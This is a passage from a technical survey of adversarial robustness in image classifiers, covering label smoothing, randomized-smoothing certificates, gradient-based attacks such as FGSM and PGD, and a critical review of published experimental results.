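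Someone who trains with cross-entropy probably need not worry much about this. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) calls the failures of convex losses rather atypical. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack remains consistent under attack exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. The classifier is essentially unique exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which both classes are equally likely have total probability zero. In the counterexample, every input is of this kind. The paper also bounds how quickly the attacked error rate falls as the attacked loss does. If the optimal attack leaves every input clearly more likely to be of one class, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss, under mild conditions that convex losses can meet. Whether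 these bounds are the best possible is an open question.

All of these theorems concern losses that include the attack. Training on soft labels alone removes it from the loss, and the result is then easy to work out for unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier. Suppose the positive class has probability η at some input. Hard-label training gives it a probability of η, and soft-label training gives it (1 − α)η + α(1 − η). For α below ½, both exceed ½ for exactly the same inputs, so the two classifiers make the same decision at every input the data can produce. The same is true with many classes as long as the true class keeps the largest share of the label. In this idealised case, label smoothing therefore has no effect on robustness at inputs the data can produce. Any benefit must come from the limitations of real networks and training, or from the classifier's behaviour on inputs that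 the data never produce. Adversarial images may well be among those inputs, and neither loss determines how the classifier labels them.

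## What has been proved about averaging predictions over noise

Soft labels do not determine how a classifier treats inputs that never occur in the data. Randomized smoothing uses such inputs directly. It takes a vote over the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image, few of which resemble anything in an ordinary training set. The vote takes far more computation than label smoothing, but it lets the defender prove for a given image that no change below a certain size alters the answer, whichever attack produced it.

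### Hard votes and averaged probabilities

In this section, f is the hard base classifier, F is the soft classifier behind it, and ξ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every feature. The symbol δ, which stood for the noise in the first section, now stands for the attacker's change, as it did in the second. The hard smoothed classifier g, from the first section, returns the class that f gives most often on the copies x + ξ.

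The soft smoothed classifier averages the probabilities instead of counting answers:

G(x) = E[F(x + ξ)],

where E denotes the average over the noise. Its answer is the class with the highest averaged probability.

The two versions usually agree, but they can differ when some copies get more confident answers than others. Suppose there are two classes, and six of ten noisy copies give the true class a probability of 0.55 while the other four give it 0.05. The true class wins the vote six to four, but its averaged probability is only 0.35, so G picks the other class.

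Even if f is a step function, the vote shares change smoothly as x moves. Their rate of change is also bounded, and the certificate depends on that bound.

### The certified radius

Earlier work had already proved guarantees for this method, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let A be the most common answer on noisy copies of x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns A for every input closer to x, in Euclidean distance, than

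R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a certified radius R of 0.32, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 0.58. A larger σ raises R if the vote stays the same, but usually makes the vote less decisive.

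The proof identifies the worst base classifier that would produce the observed vote. With two classes, we know only that f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies around x. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the copies scatter around x + δ instead. This does the most damage if f returns B on the copies farthest in the direction of δ, because the probability of those copies grows by the largest factor. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The vote changes only when the attacker moves the input across that boundary, and with p_B = 1 − p_A this distance equals R. To prove that no other f is worse, Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

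*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that connects the certificate to steepness. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A change δ can therefore lower the value for A and raise the value for B by at most ‖δ‖/σ each, so the two values cannot meet before ‖δ‖ reaches R. The same argument works for averaged probabilities, so the soft smoothed classifier has a certificate of the same form.

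Neither proof assumes anything about f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, because the certificate then depends only on the vote shares.

R is the largest radius that can be certified from f's two vote shares alone, because the linear classifier from the proof would produce the same shares and fail just beyond R.

### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples.

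1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class, A.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would count that luck again. Step 4 gives the runner-up all the remaining probability, which is the most cautious choice.

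The 99.9% confidence level in step 3 leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate is false. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if the classifier returns A for all 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Predicting without certifying is much faster. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, although the procedure abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

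An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A change slightly shorter than R cannot make g return another class, but it can bring the vote close to a tie, and a defender with a limited number of samples then has to abstain. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from the ideal vote, but it does not guarantee that the system will keep returning answers.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3, their best result was 12%, using σ = 1, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

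### Attacking and training with gradients

Plain FGSM fails against g because each vote is a step function, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero. It fails against rounding for the same reason.

Salman and colleagues replace the argmax in each vote by the softmax, which means attacking G in place of g. They search within a Euclidean budget for the input x' that maximises

−log E[F(x' + ξ)_y],

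the cross-entropy of the averaged probability of the true class y. To estimate the gradient, they draw m noise samples, average the m probabilities and differentiate the logarithm of the average. Taking the sign of this gradient and making a single step would be FGSM against the soft smoothed classifier. They mostly take several steps.

The order of the logarithm and the average matters a great deal. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average of −log F, and the attack worked poorly. Suppose one altered image makes the classifier give the true class a probability of 0.000001 on one noisy copy in ten and 0.9 on the rest, while another makes it give 0.4 on every copy. With two classes, only the second image fools the smoothed classifier. The average of −log F is nevertheless higher for the first image (1.48 against 0.92), because the tiny probability dominates the average. Averaging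 F before taking −log gives the second image the higher score (0.92 against 0.21), as an attack needs.

The attack also needs enough samples. With m = 1 it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, and it kept improving until m was about 128. There is another gradient formula that works even for hard votes:

∇G_y(x) = E[(ξ/σ²)·F_y(x + ξ)].

The estimate requires only the classifier's outputs, not backpropagation. In practice the resulting attack was quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from one set of samples to the next.

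Salman and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. At each step they find an image that fools the current soft smoothed classifier, add noise to it, and train the base classifier on the noisy copies. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. For ImageNet they used only one noise sample and one or two attack steps, so even a crude attack on the smoothed classifier was useful. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

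The proof does not depend on the quality of this attack. The sampling procedure above certifies the hard smoothed classifier after training, and it is valid however the base classifier was produced. A weak attack in training leads to small certified radii, but they are still correct.

### The 100-feature classifier under noise

The logistic classifier from the first section has 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, so its weight vector has Euclidean length 1. Its example input has a logit of 2, so the input is 2 units from the decision boundary.

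Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every feature makes the logit vary around 2 with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies on the correct side of the boundary is therefore Φ(2/σ), and the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(Φ(2/σ)) = 2 for any σ. This equals the true distance to the boundary because a linear classifier is the worst case in the formula's proof.

Sampling understates the classifier's robustness more when the noise is small. The classifier is equally robust at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, but the certified radii differ. At σ = 0.25, practically every copy falls on the correct side, yet the cap of 3.8σ limits the certified radius to 0.95. At σ = 1, about 97.7% of the copies fall on the correct side, and 100,000 samples would typically certify a radius of about 1.97.

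FGSM at ε = 0.25 moves the input by 2.5, beyond the certified radius, and both the vote and the base classifier choose the wrong class. At ε = 0.15 the input moves by 1.5 and the logit stays positive at 0.5, so the attack fails. The certificate guarantees this in advance, but the attack also fails against the classifier without smoothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier with two classes, g and f give the same answer at every input. The soft smoothed classifier also has the same boundary, and its loss gradient has the same signs, so FGSM produces the same image against all three.

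A certificate thus measures robustness without creating it. Voting can make a classifier more robust only where it moves the decision boundary, which requires the boundary to be curved.

Suppose a network has a thin slab of wrong answers near an image it classifies correctly, with flat sides 0.1 apart. FGSM may move the image into the slab and fool the base classifier. With σ = 0.25, however, at most 16% of the noisy copies can fall inside the slab, so the majority vote still gives the correct answer. The certificate may understate this gain in robustness. If the slab is 1.23 wide and σ = 1, 54% of the copies fall outside it when the input is at its centre, and more do when the input is anywhere else. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the outside answer everywhere, and no attack can change it. Yet the formula uses only the vote share, so at the centre it certifies a radius of just 0.1.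 This robustness helps the defender if the slab's answer was wrong, but if it was right, the smoothed classifier is now wrong throughout the slab.

### An equilibrium between one gradient step and a shift

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) proves that the fast gradient method and a randomized smoothing defence form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This seems to contradict the linear example, because if noise does nothing for a linear classifier, we would not expect it to be the best reply to a linear attack.

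In the game, an attacker and a defender each alter the input to a fixed classifier with two classes. For an input x, the attacker chooses a change a(x) and the defender simultaneously chooses a change v, both of Euclidean length at most ε. The classifier receives x + a(x) + v. The attacker scores +1 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't, and the defender scores the opposite. Each knows the other's strategy, including the probabilities if it is random. The attacker may choose a different change for every input, but the defender has to use the same v for all inputs, or draw v from the same distribution, because a real defender sees only the altered image and doesn't know the true label.

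The main assumption is that the boundary is flat within 2ε of each input, so that the classifier's score f can be replaced by its linear approximation. In a large ReLU network with many flat pieces of boundary, much of the data could violate this assumption by lying within 2ε of a place where pieces meet. Pal and Vidal consider the assumption reasonable for ReLU networks because these meeting places have zero volume, but that doesn't make the region within 2ε of them negligible.

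Under this assumption, the best attack is the L2 variant of FGSM from the first section, a step of length ε against the gradient of f for positive inputs and along it for negative ones. It reduces the margin by ε‖∇f‖₂ whatever v is, which is the most any change of that length can do, so the attacker has no reason to adapt to the defence. The same reasoning would work for FGSM itself, which limits the change to each feature, but the theorem covers only the Euclidean case.

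The defender then looks for a shift that protects as many inputs as possible. A shift v protects x if

sgn(f(x))·(f(x) + ∇f(x)·v) ≥ ε‖∇f(x)‖₂,

which means that the shifted input has enough margin to survive the attack. Let φ(v) be the share of the data that v protects. The equilibrium defence draws v at random from the shifts for which φ is largest, and the share of inputs that survive is that largest value.

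This differs from Gaussian averaging because the distribution depends on the classifier and the data, the defender takes one draw instead of a vote over many, and every draw has length at most ε. Pal and Vidal note that the defender doesn't need randomness, since always using one of the best shifts does equally well.

In the linear example, suppose half the inputs come from each class, all have a margin of 2, and both players can move inputs by up to 2.5. With no defence, every attack succeeds. If the defender adds a shift of 0.5 towards the positive side, the positive inputs have a margin of 2.5 and survive (in the theorem a tie goes to the defender; a slightly longer shift would avoid it). The negative inputs now have a margin of 1.5 and still fail. The shift raises robust accuracy from 0% to 50%, but no shift protects both classes. Adding 0.5 to the classifier's constant term would have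 had the same effect. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the vote leaves the boundary where it was and both classes remain vulnerable.

Pal and Vidal tested their defence on every pair of classes in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. On MNIST, the shift raised average accuracy from 53% to 71% against the single gradient step, and from 72% to 94% against PGD. PGD lowered accuracy less than the single step because they scored the linearised classifier, for which the single step is optimal by construction. The figures therefore illustrate the theorem but are weak evidence about how the real networks would have fared.

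The defender has to estimate the best shift from training data. The paper bounds the average estimation error by 4√(m·log n / n) for m features and n examples. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and about 12,000 training images for two digits, this is about 3.1. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, a bound of 3.1 guarantees nothing, though Pal and Vidal report that the estimates converged faster than the bound requires.

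### From a Euclidean radius to a budget per feature

The certified radius R is a Euclidean distance. An FGSM step that changes all d features by ε has length ε√d, so the certificate covers any per-feature budget below R/√d. In the 100-feature example, R is 2 and the conversion gives 2/10 = 0.2, exactly the budget at which FGSM reaches the boundary. The conversion is exact there only because all the weights have the same size. If one feature had a weight of 1 and the other 99 had weights of 0, R would still be 2 and the conversion would still give 0.2, but an attacker would need a budget of 2.

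CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, so √d is about 55. The table shows the certified accuracy of the best classifier at each of several radii, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in a column.

| Certified radius | Budget per feature | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% | 38% |
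| 1.75 | 8.1/255 | 10% | 24% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the proof therefore covers at most about a quarter of the images. At 2/255, the conversion still gave strong results for its time. With extra training data, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method they list. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 8/255 would require a radius of about 12, far above the largest radii in either paper.

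Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution can do little to improve certificates for per-feature budgets. When the noise is drawn independently for each feature from the same symmetric continuous distribution, the largest per-feature budget that can be certified from the vote shares falls at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. With σ = 0.25, d = 3,072 and a vote of 99% to 1%, their bound caps the budget at about 8/255 for any such noise, and the Gaussian certificate gives 2.7/255. Uniform noise is worse, because its largest certifiable budget falls as 1/d.

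The proof uses the same arithmetic as the first section's comparison of FGSM with random signs. Its base classifier adds up the features. The attacker's shift of that sum grows with the number of features d, while the spread from independent noise grows only with √d. The defender can't rule out such a base classifier by looking at the votes.

Kumar and colleagues hold σ fixed, but a defender may be able to increase it for higher-resolution images. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of an image tolerate more noise before the content disappears. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging over blocks of 16 pixels divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. In this ideal case, R and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the certified per-feature budget stays the same.

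For Euclidean budgets, Kumar and colleagues found no such loss. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the Euclidean radius that is consistent with this, although it includes a factor of 5/√d. The other factor is the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with fixed σ, this radius is roughly σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound is about 5σ.

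### Shrinking decision regions

Defenders who want large radii need a large σ, which distorts the classifier. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that a bounded decision region shrinks under enough smoothing and eventually vanishes. The effect can be drastic in high dimensions, where Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 14 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. If the base classifier assigns one class inside a ball of radius 10 and another class everywhere outside it, an input at the centre is safe from any change shorter than 10. But nearly all its noisy copies fall outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier gets the input wrong even without an attack.

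Good certified results depend heavily on training the base classifier on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues tested a base classifier trained without noise that scored at least 78% on every CIFAR-10 class. Smoothing it at σ = 0.25 reduced accuracy to zero on at least eight of the ten classes.

Accuracy remains uneven across classes even when the classifier is trained with noise. With noise training at σ = 0.12, average accuracies for the worst and best classes were 68% and 93%. At σ = 1 they were 21% and 73%, and cats did especially badly. The mean certified radius among correctly classified images rose steadily, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. When misclassified images were counted as zero, however, the mean peaked at about 0.5 for σ between 0.5 and 1 and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3. Reporting the radii of only the correctly classified images therefore makes increasing the noise look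 like an improvement at every step.

### Larger and cheaper certificates since 2025

Some images tolerate more noise than others, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each. But an attacker might then change the image so that the defender chooses a different σ, and the original proof would no longer apply. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified ball. To guarantee this, it uses a second smoothed classifier, which picks σ from a short list and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their chances of failure add up.

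This takes about 60% more computation per prediction. On CIFAR-10, the reported relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods with adjustable noise were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) also cleans each noisy copy before the base classifier labels it. Better denoisers make the votes more decisive without any change to the theory.

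The statistics can also be improved. Step 4 of the sampling procedure certifies nothing when p_A is below ½, even if the runner-up is far behind, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ when p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2. Using the full formula requires valid confidence bounds for several classes at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted error by the number of classes, 1,000 on ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) groups the rare classes together so that the error is divided by a much smaller number. It also gives a counterexample to a shortcut in earlier papers that divided the error by only two. Certificates computed with that shortcut can be false more often than their stated error rate.

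Several proposals from 2026 aim to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares directly, then corrects its predictions with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a safety margin. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates that take little computation and have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs and not for each one. Such guarantees normally require new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration examples. An attacker's images do not, so a defender has to be more careful when using these methods to certify an image that may already be altered than when using the original sampling procedure, which is valid at any input.

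*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it reports 76.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. This large a gain deserves some caution, because the method relies on a linear approximation that the original theorem doesn't need, and that approximation may be inaccurate for noisy copies far from the image. The radius is measured in the L1 norm. An FGSM step that changes all 3,072 features by ε has an L1 length of 3,072ε, so a radius of 3 only covers ε up to 0.25/255, a quarter of one intensity level in an 8-bit image.

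## Experiments that score smoothing with the fast gradient sign method

Certificates cover only a minority of images at the usual perturbation budgets, and label smoothing provides none. Most of the evidence for smoothing as a defence therefore comes from attacking trained networks and counting their errors. In the simplest design, experimenters train the same network with and without smoothing, attack both versions with FGSM at a fixed budget, and compare robust accuracy. They normally use each network's own gradient to make the images that attack it.

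A network that classifies an image correctly after FGSM may still misclassify it under another perturbation within the budget. The features of a CIFAR-10 image can each be moved by exactly ε in 2³⁰⁷² combinations, and FGSM tries one. If smoothing raises accuracy under FGSM, the network may have fewer adversarial examples, or one gradient step may have become worse at finding them.

### Networks without a defence

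Goodfellow and colleagues attacked three undefended classifiers in 2014. Two of them were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. In *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attacked two baselines for a new kind of label smoothing. Both were residual networks (ResNets), a deeper and more modern design. The last two rows of the table come from their paper.

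| Dataset | Classifier | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax, no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1, rescaled | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-29 | 8/255 | 82.46% | not given |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 91.07% | not given |

With ten classes, random guessing gives a 90% error rate. The MNIST maxout network did about as badly, but its average confidence was 97.6%, so an operator could not have caught the attacked digits by looking for low-confidence predictions. The softmax classifier did worse than guessing because the attack pushes each image away from its true class. Without an attack, ResNet-29 misclassified 7% of its test images and ResNet-50 misclassified 24%.

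The budgets are not all on the same scale. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images so that the features had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it does not convert directly into a fraction of the pixel range.

They also ran an early test of noise as a defence. They trained maxout networks on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered, either by the full perturbation budget or by a random amount within it. Under FGSM, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

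Even that last figure may overstate the network's robustness. FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with its own gradient. An attacker who has a network's own gradient should do at least as well as one who uses examples made for another network, so the result suggests that the gradient had become less useful for finding the network's weak points.

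### Soft labels alone

Zhang and colleagues propose online label smoothing, which divides the leftover probability among the wrong classes by their resemblance to the correct class instead of equally. The soft label for "cat" is the average of the network's predicted class probabilities for the cat images it classified correctly in the previous pass through the training data, so "dog" receives more than "automobile". Training then minimises a mixture of the losses on this soft label and the hard label.

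On CIFAR-10, ordinary label smoothing lowered the error rate under FGSM only from 82.5% to 79.5%, while the online version lowered it to 60.4%. On ImageNet, the online version lowered the error rate from 91.1% to 75.8%, and ordinary smoothing lowered it to 74.4%, which is still more than three times the same network's error rate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to tighter clusters, which leave fewer images near a decision boundary. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously explain why ordinary smoothing helped more than five times as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

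Goibert and Dohmatob tested ordinary label smoothing and their three variants of it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives robust accuracy under FGSM for ordinary label smoothing. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and α is the weight taken from the true class in the soft label.

| Network | Budget | α = 0.005 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.05 | 81.8% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
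| MNIST, linear | 0.2 | 53.2% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.2 | 84.0% | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| SVHN, LeNet | 0.05 | 40.4% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 25.4% | 34.5% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |

They conclude that smoothing beat ordinary training without reducing clean accuracy, and that the choice of variant mattered little. On CIFAR-10, with α = 0.4 and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), adversarial label smoothing reached 43% accuracy and the variant with an adjustable temperature reached 45%, compared with 39% for the ordinary version. At a budget of 0.2, the ordinary version was about as accurate as guessing.

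It is hard to believe that the linear MNIST results show real robustness. Without smoothing, the classifier's accuracy was below 1% at a budget of 0.2, and taking half a percentage point of the label away from the true class appears to have raised it to about half. With the temperature variant at α = 0.1, accuracy fell only from 52.5% at a budget of 0.2 to 45.7% at 0.4, although doubling the budget roughly doubles how much the attack can change a linear classifier's logits.

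This pattern could arise if the attack maximised the smoothed training loss instead of ordinary cross-entropy. With two classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss rises again once the margin passes 2.2. For an image with a margin of 5, FGSM would therefore raise the loss by increasing the margin, which makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. Such images would stay correctly classified at any budget.

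An attack that works directly on the classifier's outputs would not have this problem. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 3.6% with smoothing at α = 0.005 and to 2.5% without smoothing. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so these figures do not contradict the FGSM results, but they give no evidence that smoothing protects the classifier.

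### Soft labels with noise

Shafahi and colleagues obtained much higher scores on CIFAR-10 by combining smoothing with Gaussian noise added to the training images, a combination that has stronger theoretical support. The noise had a standard deviation of 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. They also smoothed heavily. One of their labels gave the true class 0.145 and each of the other nine classes 0.095, and the loss on such a label is lowest when the true class's logit is only 0.42 above the rest.

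Shafahi and colleagues also tried logit squeezing, which keeps hard labels and adds a penalty on the size of the logits. The table compares the accuracy of both methods with that of an adversarially trained network from 2017, under perturbations of up to 8/255. For the black-box columns, they built the attacks against a public, adversarially trained network.

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | White-box FGSM | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD, 7 steps |
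|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels and noise | 92.9% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 92.7% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 70.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 67.0% | 63.4% |

The figure of "over 73%" in their introduction is for black-box PGD, not FGSM. They ran four versions of that attack, using two losses, each with and without a random starting point, and the network with soft labels scored between 71.6% and 73.2%. The 64% figure for the adversarially trained network comes from the paper that introduced it, so the two networks may not have been tested on the same images.

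Against white-box FGSM, soft labels with noise beat adversarial training by 19 points. Part of that lead probably reflects a gradient that misleads a single-step attack, because FGSM was slightly less effective against both new methods when it used the network's own gradient than when it used images made with another network. The same warning sign appeared in the 2014 experiment with adversarial training. Here, the adversarially trained network showed the normal order, with the white-box attack 11 points more damaging.

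It is also unclear how much the soft labels contributed, because Shafahi and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 network trained with noise alone. They do report one for MNIST, where accuracy under black-box FGSM at a budget of 0.3 was 24% with soft labels alone, 87.6% with noise alone and 87.8% with both. Adding soft labels to noise therefore raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, though black-box FGSM may be too weak an attack to reveal a difference.

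### How strong the smoothing should be

More noise improved accuracy only up to a point. In the MNIST networks with soft labels, accuracy under black-box FGSM rose from 24% without noise to 82% at a standard deviation of 0.3 and 88% at 0.5, then fell to 87% at 0.7. On CIFAR-10, with milder soft labels, accuracy under white-box FGSM fell from 75% to 72% and then 67% as the standard deviation rose from 20 to 30 and then 40. The best amount of label smoothing, α, also varied. In Goibert and Dohmatob's results, α = 0.1 was the best of three values for SVHN at a budget of 0.05, the largest value was best for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and the smallest for MNIST at a budget of 0.2.

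Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, found the same rise and fall with image filters. They took the 39,156 ImageNet images that a ResNet-152 classified correctly and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. They chose PGD over weaker attacks partly because simply rounding the pixels does not undo it. They then filtered the attacked images and classified them. For each of the four best filters, accuracy rose as stronger filtering removed more of the attack, peaked, and then declined as the filter blurred away what the network needs to recognise the object.

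The best filter strength varied widely between images. At a budget of 0.01, one filter reached 72.2% accuracy when Tang and colleagues used a single strength for all images, and 83.6% when they counted an image as saved if any of 30 strengths worked. A real defender could not reach 83.6%, because choosing the strength for each image this way requires knowing its correct label.

They also held the filter fixed and varied the attack from 1 to 100 steps. Accuracy first dropped and then partly recovered, even though extra steps normally strengthen PGD. The attack had targeted the network without its filter, so further steps can fit the perturbation more closely to the unfiltered network and make it easier for a filter to disrupt.

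They also warn about the choice of test images. From the same attacked images, they could pick a subset of more than 20,000 on which a given filter scored 100% while two competing filters scored between 88% and 94%. A comparison on a small or unpublished test set can therefore favour almost any method.

Smoothing can also be applied to the filters inside a network. An ordinary convolutional network learns both filters that combine neighbouring pixels and weights that combine the filters' outputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) left the filters at their random starting values and trained only the weights that combine them. On CIFAR-10, these networks were nearly as accurate as fully trained ones and more robust to both a simple attack and a more advanced one. Smoothing the random filters made the networks even more robust.

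Cazenavette and colleagues compared random with learned filters at a perturbation budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. In their experiments, adversarial training also removed the advantage of random filters, so a defender who can train adversarially has little reason to add them.

### Negative label smoothing

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) found that labels that make a network more confident left it less exposed to FGSM. This is the opposite of what we would expect if soft labels protected a network by making it less confident. The paper is mainly about privacy attacks that reconstruct the faces on which a recognition network was trained. Ordinary label smoothing made these reconstructions better, and negative label smoothing made them much worse. Negative label smoothing gives the true class a target above 1 and the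 other classes targets slightly below 0. With three classes and α = −0.3, for example, the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

In an appendix, Struppek and colleagues attacked the same networks with adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for a ResNet-152 that tells apart 530 people in the FaceScrub collection. The targeted attacks aimed to make the network classify each image as a wrong person chosen at random.

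| Training labels | Accuracy, no attack | FGSM success, any error | FGSM success, targeted | PGD success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 97.4% | 70.1% | 7.8% | 92.4% |
| Hard | 94.9% | 96.1% | 55.6% | 99.95% |
| Negative, α = −0.05 | 91.5% | 13.4% | 22.6% | 98.5% |

Ordinary label smoothing lowered the success rate of untargeted FGSM by 26 percentage points, and negative smoothing lowered it by 83. On CelebA, another face dataset, however, ordinary smoothing barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 95% and 99% for each of three architectures. With negative smoothing, it ranged from 23% to 67%.

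Struppek and colleagues conclude that negative smoothing makes networks more robust to adversarial examples, but their targeted results are evidence against this. A targeted attack succeeds when the network classifies an image as a particular wrong person, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Yet against the negatively smoothed network, the targeted FGSM step succeeded on 22.6% of images and the untargeted step on only 13.4%. Targeted PGD succeeded on 98.5% at the same budget, which shows that adversarial examples existed for nearly every image and that untargeted FGSM failed to find them for most images.

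A vanishing gradient would explain the miss. With a negative α, the two-class soft-label loss ζ(−m) + αm keeps falling as the margin m grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. At a margin of 20, the true class's probability differs from 1 by about 2 in a billion. The gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy shrinks by the same factor, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, which removes part of the remaining gradient. The targeted attack uses the logarithm of the target class's probability. Because that probability is close to 0, the gradient of the targeted loss stays large.

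Taking more steps does not fix the gradient. Untargeted PGD succeeded on 13.9% of the images, hardly more than FGSM. Scoring these three networks only by untargeted FGSM would correctly show that negative smoothing makes this attack fail more often, but it would also rank as safest a network that another attack with the same budget fools on almost every image.

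## Experiments that compare one gradient step with stronger attacks

A classifier's good score against FGSM tells us less about its robustness the more often a stronger attack succeeds where FGSM fails. Researchers have compared one-step and many-step attacks on the same classifiers. They have also tested FGSM's assumption that the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget.

### Projected gradient descent

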